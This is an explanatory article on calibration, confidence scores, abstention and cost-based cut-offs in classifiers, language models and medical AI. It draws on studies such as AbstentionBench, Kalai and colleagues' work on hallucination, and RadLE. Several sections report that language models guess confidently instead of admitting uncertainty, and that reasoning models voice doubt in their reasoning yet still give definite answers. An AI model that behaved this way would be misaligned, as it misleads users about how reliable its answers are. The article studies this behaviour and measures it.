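The workers who remained were right on about 92% of the obvious examples. At that error rate, the seven votes for "definitely correct" in the headphones example could all be careless mistakes, but the even split over the parachute could not. Nie and colleagues also had a separate group of workers relabel 200 examples from each collection, with 100 new votes per example. The new votes were much closer to the old ones than any model's probabilities were. This rules out chance as the main source of the splits, but they could still come from a misunderstanding shared by a consistent fraction of workers.

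Rater errors may also matter less than whether raters are forced to choose one answer. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced choices distorted the selection of judges more than errors did, even when 30% of ratings contained an error. They assumed that all raters make errors at the same rate, which is unlikely among doctors with different levels of experience.

With doctors, individual mistakes are harder to separate from real ambiguity. Panels of three dermatologists agreed more often than individuals did, but voting can increase agreement in either case. For example, if every dermatologist independently has a 70% chance of choosing one diagnosis and a 30% chance of choosing another, two dermatologists will agree 58% of the time and two panels of three will agree 66% of the time.

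Pathologists also disagree about biopsies. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases from three Spanish hospitals. The pathologists' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

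## Do language and vision-language models have the same fault?

Language models share much of the fault, even though, unlike ordinary classifiers, they can write "I don't know". They often answer questions that have no answer, and the usual ways of grading and training them reward this. The confidence they state has often been too high, although for some models released in July 2026 it came close to their accuracy on one task.

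A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it applies softmax to every token in its vocabulary, much as the wildlife camera's network does to five species. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes pictures as input.

### Three ways to read confidence

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in at least three ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answer.

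Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. If there are several tokens, people usually take the geometric mean:

confidence = exp(average of log(probability of each token))

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets a confidence of 0.62.

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when asked for one. The model generates it like any other text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

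Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so agreement was one third, the lowest possible for three runs.

Suppose a model reasons in writing about the cat in the tall grass before naming it. The reasoning arrives at "leopard" in six of ten runs and "lion" in the other four, so agreement is 0.6. But in each run the reasoning has already reached an answer before the model writes its final word, so that word may have a token probability of 0.99 every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give this as the reason token probability was much too high in their experiments.

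*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* points out that token probability reflects how fluent the sentence is as well as how confident the model is in the answer. Long captions contain more improbable words, which lowers the score even when the caption is right.

None of these measures shows whether a vision-language model used the image. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that such models can give nearly the same spread of answers when a blank image replaces the real one. An answer based only on the wording of the question can have a high token probability and be the same in every run.

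As a remedy, the researchers trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal values. They penalised the network during training unless it gave a correct answer clearly higher confidence with the real picture than with a black one. Averaged over five models, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.071 and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.786, better than the seven other methods they tried. It needs access to those internal values, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

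### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that false answers have a statistical origin and persist because of how models are graded. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The researchers' theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get roughly 20% or more of birthday facts wrong after this stage.

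Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2, while "I don't know" scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t / (1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, the expected score of an answer is

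p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For the guess at 20%:

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. Kang and colleagues gave their abstaining classifier a reward of −4 for a wrong label, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%.

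The scoring rule can greatly affect how models rank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One declines those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and scores 68 on average, with 32 wrong answers, so it ranks higher. If each wrong answer lost a point, the model that guesses would average 36 and rank lower.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with some false statements. They argue that adding a few special tests for false answers would not help much, because developers mostly compete on the main tests.

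The arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to models that can search the web, since a search sometimes finds nothing. It is less clear how much of the problem it explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules. Their evidence is about what the tests reward rather than what the models learned from them.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models decline to answer when they should. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. For example, a person might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made more questions of this kind by deleting everything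 before the final question in maths and science problems.

They counted a response as abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty, or pointed out what was missing. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that always declined would have perfect recall, so they also checked how often models declined answerable questions and found that this was generally not a problem.

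Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size barely mattered. Among Meta's Llama models, the one with 405 billion parameters (adjustable weights) abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even on maths and science, where reasoning training raises accuracy. When the researchers let one of the models write more reasoning before answering, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

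Two models are a small sample, but a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. Tülu 3 is a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models abstained less often after the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In this case, a program checked the answers to determine the reward.

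A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a follow-up, likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the failure as an inability to reason about uncertainty. But the written doubts suggest that at least some failures occur because training rarely rewarded the models for acting on such doubts. The models also abstained more when a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, described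 when to decline, which would be odd if they had no usable information about which questions were unanswerable.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani and colleagues tested whether a different reward could fix the confidence itself. The usual reward in reasoning training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a lucky guess full credit. They had the model also state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, and subtracted its squared error, which is the Brier score of that single answer:

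reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average if the model states 100%. If it states 20%, the average is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.04, the highest possible for that guess. An answer with chance p of being right scores at most p² on average, and only if the model states p. Since p² rises with p, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

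A logarithmic penalty, like the one in cross-entropy, lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0%, scores zero, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the evidence was often incomplete. In these results, AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones:

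| Training reward | Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | Stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong | Token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| With confidence term | Stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The results for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward are consistent with it stating 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its ECE equaled its error rate, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its token probabilities were just as inflated on average, but they did help separate right answers from wrong ones.

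Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Their results show this on datasets other than the training task, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed. On the training task, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose while confidence was already near its maximum.

The confidence term lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task. On other datasets the error was still 0.21, which is worse than the 0.165 of Guo and colleagues' overconfident ResNet on CIFAR-100. A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on other datasets, but it requires running two models.

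This reward doesn't train a model to decline. A guess that the model correctly reports as 20% likely to be right still gets a reward slightly above zero, so the model keeps answering, and the reader has to decide what to do with a 20% answer.

In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) tried the same reward and several rival methods on small vision-language models. Before training, the smaller of their two main models had an average ECE of 0.421 over 13 sets of visual questions. The best existing method lowered it to 0.167, and their own method lowered it to 0.098.

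Their method asks for one confidence score for what the model sees and another for its reasoning, then combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. Scores of 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. The improvement was uneven. ECE fell to 0.017 on one set of everyday questions but was still 0.335 on a set of college-level questions.

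### Real photograph or AI portrait?

Those experiments used small models. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, including some of the strongest of mid-2026, on a forced-choice task that 1,667 adults had also done. Each person or model saw one face at a time and had to answer "REAL" or "AI".

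Kim and colleagues started from 70 real photographs and had two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, each make a version of every face. Each person practised on four portraits with feedback, then judged 20 portraits, half of them real. The models saw four labelled examples, then judged 198 portraits and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each. People and models were both scored by balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI portraits equal weight.

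The adults averaged 85.2%, ranging from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for people in their sixties. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 reached 87.1%. Of the five models released in time for a second round in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88.6%.

Balanced accuracy depends on both how well an observer can tell AI portraits from real photographs and which answer the observer favours when unsure. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It assumes that each portrait gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is AI-made, and that these amounts form one bell curve for real photographs and another for AI portraits. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the observer's cut-off for answering "AI", measured from the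 midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the observer answers "AI" on weaker evidence.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

A hit is an AI portrait labeled as AI, and a false alarm is a real photograph labeled as AI. The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 15 of the 66 real photographs AI. A hit rate of exactly 1 would make d′ infinite, so the researchers add half to each count, which gives rates of 132.5/133 and 15.5/67. Their z values are 2.67 and −0.73, so d′ = 3.41 and c = −0.97. The same calculation for some other models gives:

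| Model | Balanced accuracy | AI portraits caught | Real photographs called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

Both July leaders were better at telling the portraits apart than people in their twenties, who had a d′ of 2.33. Claude Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity of all, but its cut-off removed much of the benefit. If the bell curves describe the model well, moving the cut-off to the halfway point would have raised its balanced accuracy from 88.6% to about 96%. Because there was no "can't tell" option, the cut-off decided every doubtful case, and all of Claude Fable 5's errors were on real photographs.

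Kim and colleagues report that people, by contrast, had a criterion near zero at every age. But the human figures are averages over many people, while each model is a single observer. Some people may lean strongly towards "AI" and others towards "REAL", and their criteria would still average out near zero.

### Better confidence, unstable answers

In their title, Kim and colleagues say that models have not matched people's "calibration", by which they mainly mean this balance between the two answers. Calibration can also mean that confidence matches accuracy, and the July models did well by that measure. The researchers subtracted each model's balanced accuracy from its average stated confidence. Eleven of the 14 June models were overconfident, by up to 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. The gap was +0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and −5.7 for Claude Fable 5, which was slightly underconfident.

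Because the gap is an average, it can be near zero even when confidence is a weak guide to individual mistakes, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's confidence averaged about 94% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, a difference of 8.5 points. For most June models, the difference was less than 2 points. There is no direct human comparison, because people rated their confidence once, after the whole test.

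The models' explanations gave even less warning. Each model wrote a sentence of reasoning with its answer, and essentially none of the 3,738 sentences expressed uncertainty or mentioned intuition, while 49% of people said they had relied partly on a feeling.

The answers were also unstable. Each model judged the portraits six times, with a different set of labelled examples each time, and on average 25.7% of portraits received a different answer at least once. Some of this variation was random. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt 15 days later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers, compared with 6.8% when the examples changed. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 9.1% and 11.4%, so most of its instability was present even when the examples stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over five sets of examples but fell to 84.5% on one of them.

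The study tested one narrow task with curated images. AI portraits made up half of the images each person saw and two thirds of those the models saw. All of them came from the July 2025 versions of two generators, so the results are weak evidence about spotting fakes from newer generators or among ordinary photographs. The portraits have also been online since August 2025, and newer models may have trained on some of them, which would inflate their scores. The human sample was self-selected and mostly under 40. Neither people nor models could decline to answer, so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have declined on any of the 17 AI portraits it called real.

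## When does cutting a score into yes or no make errors worse?

Cutting a score into yes or no does little harm if the score is an accurate probability, the cut-off reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is, and nobody needs the score afterwards. Errors do more harm when one of these conditions fails, or when the expected harm from guessing on a doubtful case outweighs the burden of sending it to a person.

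### A cut-off from the cost of each mistake

Let p be the true probability that a picture from the camera beside the cattle pen shows a leopard. A false alarm costs C_FP and a missed leopard costs C_FN. If the buzzer sounds, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Sounding it is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

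If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The buzzer should then sound for many pictures that probably don't show a leopard. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is right only when both mistakes are equally bad.

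The rule requires p, but a camera only produces a score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated and no other information is available, the best strategy is to treat it as p. For a single decision, though, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the score only has to be calibrated at the cut-off and on the correct side of it everywhere else.

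So an overconfident score can be harmless if it still ranks the pictures correctly. If pictures with a true p of 0.1 get a score of 0.02, a cut-off of 0.02 leads to the right decisions. Elkan recommends finding such a cut-off by experiment for naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme but whose ranking tends to be right. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes doing this by trying many scores as the cut-off on held-out examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Like a fitted temperature, a fitted cut-off can become wrong when conditions change.

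### Which errors in the score change a decision

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example of miscalibration that doesn't change decisions. A forecaster predicts a 0.4 chance of rain on days when the true chance is 0.2, and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5 would make the same choices with the correct probabilities. These forecasts are underconfident, but overconfidence is just as harmless when the score is on the same side of the cut-off as the true probability.

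The same forecasts would mislead someone who hates getting wet and takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.3. That person would carry one every day the forecast is 0.4, though the true chance on those days is 0.2, too low to justify carrying it.

When a score does fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, the extra expected cost is

|p − cut-off| × (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, staying silent at a true p of 0.11 has an expected loss 0.1 higher than sounding the buzzer, while at 0.5 the difference is 4. Wrong decisions close to the cut-off therefore do little harm on average, but the harm may not be small for the person concerned, such as a loan applicant whose answer flips after a tiny change in the score.

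The overconfidence that temperature scaling corrects pushes a two-class network's probabilities away from 0.5. It never changes a forced decision when the cut-off is 0.5, which is the right cut-off if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With a cut-off of 0.1, it can turn a true probability of 0.2 into a score of 0.05, so the classifier answers no when it should answer yes. This kind of overconfidence therefore affects forced decisions only when one mistake is worse than the other, as is usually the case in medicine and security.

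Since the harm depends on the decision, Hu and Wu propose measuring miscalibration by the largest average loss it could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that this worst-case loss lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE, so an ECE of 0.2 could mean a loss anywhere from 0.04 to 0.4.

Nobody can measure this worst case reliably from a finite sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never gives the same probability twice. Because each probability appears only once, one could replace each forecast in hindsight with the actual outcome, so the measured loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample is. They propose, roughly, that people round the scores before acting on them, so that many cases share each value. They prove that a new measure then limits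 the loss for every decision and can be estimated from far less data.

### Adding the option to refer

Chow's rule, from 1970, lets a classifier refer a case to a person for a fixed penalty. In the simplest version, each mistake has a penalty of 1 and each referral has a penalty of c, so the system should refer a case when its top probability is 1 − c or less. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) note in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that when c = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

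When the two mistakes have different costs, there are two separate cut-offs. With C_ref as the cost of a referral, silence costs more than referral when p × C_FN > C_ref, and the buzzer costs more than referral when (1 − p) × C_FP > C_ref. The system should therefore refer when

C_ref / C_FN < p < 1 − C_ref / C_FP

Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives these cut-offs and more general ones. With costs of 1 and 9 and a referral cost of 0.3, the ranger should get every picture with p between 0.033 and 0.7. The 0.3 must include the ranger's time, the delay, and any mistakes the ranger makes. At a referral cost of 0.9, the two cut-offs meet at p = 0.1, and at any higher referral cost, referral never lowers the expected cost.

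Here is what some errors in the score would do at these costs. "Extra cost" is the expected cost above that of the best available choice:

| True p | Stated p | Forced choice | Extra cost | With referral | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Yes (correct) | 0 | Yes (correct) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes (correct) | 0 | Yes, should refer | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | No, should be yes | 1.0 | Refer (correct) | 0 |
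| 0.20 | 0.02 | No, should be yes | 1.0 | No, should refer | 1.5 |

In the second row, overconfidence doesn't affect the forced choice, because a p of 0.5 is far above 0.1. But it stops the picture from reaching the ranger, so the expected cost is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same as for a system without a referral option. In the third row, the opposite happens. The wrong score would have caused a costly miss in a forced choice, but it is still uncertain enough for the ranger to see the picture.

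*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. Inexact probabilities can still lead to the right decision, since a score only has to be on the right side of two cut-offs. An overconfident network tends to miss even this target because it gives few cases a score in the middle range, where it would abstain.

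The cost of a referral is also often unknown, so people pick a round number. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) shows that with two classes, a rule that refers cases with a confidence below 0.5 refers nothing, because confidence never falls that low.

### Rare leopards and false alarms

How many alarms are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all pictures that show a leopard. These are the results for 10,000 pictures when the buzzer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

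| Base rate | Leopard pictures | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

The network is equally good at telling leopards from other animals in both rows. At a base rate of 1%, there are so many other pictures that 5% of them outnumber the leopards.

The buzzer can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. With a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, an alarm that is true 15% of the time is still above the cut-off of 0.1. The 495 false alarms and 10 misses have a total cost of 495 + 90 = 585, while switching the buzzer off would mean 100 misses at a cost of 900. At a base rate of 0.5%, however, only 8% of alarms are true, and the total cost is about 543 with the buzzer on and 450 with it off.

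At a base rate of 1%, referring every alarm to a ranger would cost less than half as much as acting on every alarm. The 585 referrals would cost about 176 at 0.3 each, and the misses would add 90, for a total of 266.

A change in the base rate also makes a calibrated score wrong. Elkan proves a formula for the correction, which is easiest to write in odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

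At a base rate of 10%, the odds that an alarm is true are 2 to 1. If the base rate drops to 1%, its odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, a factor of 11. The odds that an alarm is true fall by the same factor, to 2/11, which is a probability of 0.15, as in the table. The formula assumes that only the mix of animals changes, and that both leopards and other animals still look as they did in the training pictures.

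People often train a network on equal numbers of each class even when one class is rare, which can make its scores for the rare class far too high. If such a network is calibrated on its training mix and gives a picture a score of 0.9, the correct probability at a base rate of 1% is only 0.083. That is too low for a yes, even with a cut-off of 0.1.

### When the next step sees only the label

If the camera passes on only the word "leopard", a picture that scored 0.12 looks the same as one that scored 0.99. Losing the score does harm when a later step has to rank cases, add other evidence, or make a decision where errors have different consequences, but not when only the buzzer uses the label and its cut-off is right. A person who sees only the label may also defer to it when it is wrong.

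For example, two cameras photograph the same animal in a place where 10% of animals are leopards, and each returns a calibrated score of 0.4 for "leopard". With a cut-off of 0.5, both report "no leopard". Each score raises the odds of a leopard from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six. If the cameras' errors are independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, which is a probability of 0.8. This calculation requires the scores and can't be done from the two "no" labels alone.

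Medical statisticians have studied a similar loss in research data. In an example from *Checking assumptions*, a paper on analysing sex and gender in health research, splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's power to detect an effect as much as discarding 36% of the data. The figure assumes bell-shaped data and describes variables in a study, so it doesn't tell us how much a classifier's users lose.

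Relying on a label can throw away other information, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in 2018. An Uber test vehicle struck a woman walking a bicycle across a road (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). According to Fortune (2019), the vehicle's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then changed the label several times.

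*Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Uber's self-driving software reset its tracking each time it relabelled the pedestrian, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it was too late to brake safely. Her earlier positions could have shown that she was moving, regardless of her label.

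The crash had other causes too. The design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and police found that the safety driver was watching a television show. The software chose among several labels rather than simply between yes and no.

### The same mistake in many places

If 1,000 ranches each have a 5% chance of a wrong decision on a given night, the expected number of errors is 50, whether or not they all use the same model. But a shared model makes bad nights much worse, because fog or an unfamiliar animal can fool every copy at once. With n decisions, an error rate of q, and a correlation of r between any two errors, the variance of the number of errors is

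n × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When errors are independent, their correlation r is zero and the standard deviation is about 7. Raising r to 0.1 increases the standard deviation to about 69, which makes a night with 150 errors fairly ordinary instead of practically impossible.

Correlated errors matter when the damage grows faster than the number of errors, for instance because a region has enough rangers for 80 incidents but not for 150. They also matter when people rely on a second check. Two checks that each miss 5% of leopards will both miss 0.25% of them if their errors are independent, but 2.6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Running the same model twice on the same picture adds no protection.

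A fixed cut-off also biases the errors in one direction. If 1,000 pictures have a true p of 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.5, all of them are labelled yes, so all 400 mistakes are false alarms. But a mistake that one model repeats everywhere is easier to notice than 1,000 unrelated ones, and a single correction fixes it.

### Mistakes that leave no record

Some wrong decisions never show up in the data. Elkan points out that a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The bank's accounts therefore show bad loans but not wrongful refusals.

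Say a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 5, so lending pays if the chance of default is below 1/6. The bank's model is wrong about two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Predicted default rate | True default rate | Decision | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | Lend | 250 defaults |
| B | 25% | 10% | Refuse | Nothing |

The bank will soon notice its mistake with group A. In group B, it gives up 900 × 1 − 100 × 5 = 400 in profit, but it sees no outcome that would show the prediction was wrong. If the bank retrains its model only on loans it made, it will correct the errors that led it to lend too much but may keep those that led it to refuse loans.

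As a test, the bank could lend to 50 randomly chosen people from group B. If the model is right about them, this costs about 25, which is small compared with the 400 at stake. Such a test is much harder to justify where a wrong "yes" could kill someone.

The cattle-pen camera has the same problem if rangers look only at pictures that set off the buzzer. At a base rate of 1%, they would find 90 leopards among 585 alarms and learn that most alarms are false. But they wouldn't know about the 10 leopards the buzzer missed, so they couldn't calculate its sensitivity. They could estimate it by also checking a random sample of the other pictures, but the sample would have to be large because only about one in 940 of those pictures shows a leopard.

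### The case for a hard cut

Some actions are binary, such as sounding a buzzer or operating on a patient. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that decisions need categories, but argues that statistical analysis does not. The need to decide is a good reason to cut the score into yes or no at the moment of action, but not to discard it before then.

Speed is a stronger argument for forcing a choice, because a leopard may reach the cattle before a ranger has opened the picture. The cost of referral should include that delay, and once it exceeds 0.9 in the example, forcing a choice is better.

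A fixed cut-off also gives the same answer to any two cases with the same score, whereas two dermatologists often disagree about the same patient. But two photographs of the same leopard may still get different scores and fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

Simple cut-offs can help when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study from a coronary care unit, argues that a model using the full range of each measurement can become unstable when there are few recorded outcomes. Cut-offs that doctors set in advance may then be easier to reproduce and to use at the bedside. This seems reasonable, but it concerns the measurements that go into a risk score rather than the decision based on that score.

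The argument from accountability is that anyone can inspect and dispute a published cut-off. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* does this with the 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease suggested as a starting point for prescribing statins. If the risks are accurate, this cut-off implies that missing a case is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who didn't need it. By the same calculation, the 3% cut-off in some cancer referral guidelines implies a ratio of about 32.

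*Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* argues that a single 3% threshold ignores how much cancers differ in the harm of investigation, the effect of a delay and the benefit of treatment, but it accepts a fixed cut-off where no evidence supports a better one. Publishing the threshold makes this kind of accountability possible, since nobody could have objected to a cut-off that each doctor kept private. Accountability for a single decision also requires a record of the score. If the log contains only "no", an investigator can't tell whether the camera gave the missed leopard a score of 0.09 or 0.0001.

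## What has been measured in medicine?

Most of the evidence from medicine comes from benchmarks, in which models answer questions about past cases with known diagnoses. Many models are far more confident than accurate on these benchmarks. In a smaller group of experiments, called reader studies, doctors judge cases with advice from an AI. These studies show that wrong advice can mislead even experienced specialists. Neither kind of study measures how many patients were harmed.

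### Similar accuracy, different scores

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India runs a test of difficult scans called Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE. For the first version, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues gave five commercial models 50 cases and required a single diagnosis for each, with no statement of uncertainty (*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025). Radiologists averaged 83%, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Google's new model scored 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface.

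The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and lets models answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each model also rates its confidence from 0 to 4. A right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, however, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

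The penalty for confident mistakes can produce this difference. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, a case is worth at most 10 points. Suppose a mistake at the highest confidence costs 10, and two readers each diagnose 110 cases correctly at that confidence (the numbers are invented):

| Reader | Right | Wrong, highest confidence | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 110 | 30 | 60 | 55% | 800 |
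| Always answers | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |

On this scale, the 231-point gap between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 equals about 23 confident mistakes that could have been "I don't know". Gemini 3 Pro was even further behind the radiologists, despite its accuracy.

If the lower confidence levels are scored the same way but with smaller stakes, a model would score highest by claiming full confidence whenever it was more likely right than wrong, and declining otherwise. An answer with chance p of being right and s points at stake is worth s × (2p − 1) points on average. At p = 0.6, that is 2 points with 10 at stake but only 1 point with 5 at stake. This scoring would reward a model for declining at the right times, but not for reporting a confidence of 60% when that is accurate. The Brier-score reward in Damani and colleagues' experiments does reward accurate confidence reports.

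The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models with downloadable weights and models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a radiologist. The lab has announced a full paper on these results. It chose the original 50 cases for their difficulty, so accuracy on RadLE is a poor guide to accuracy on routine scans.

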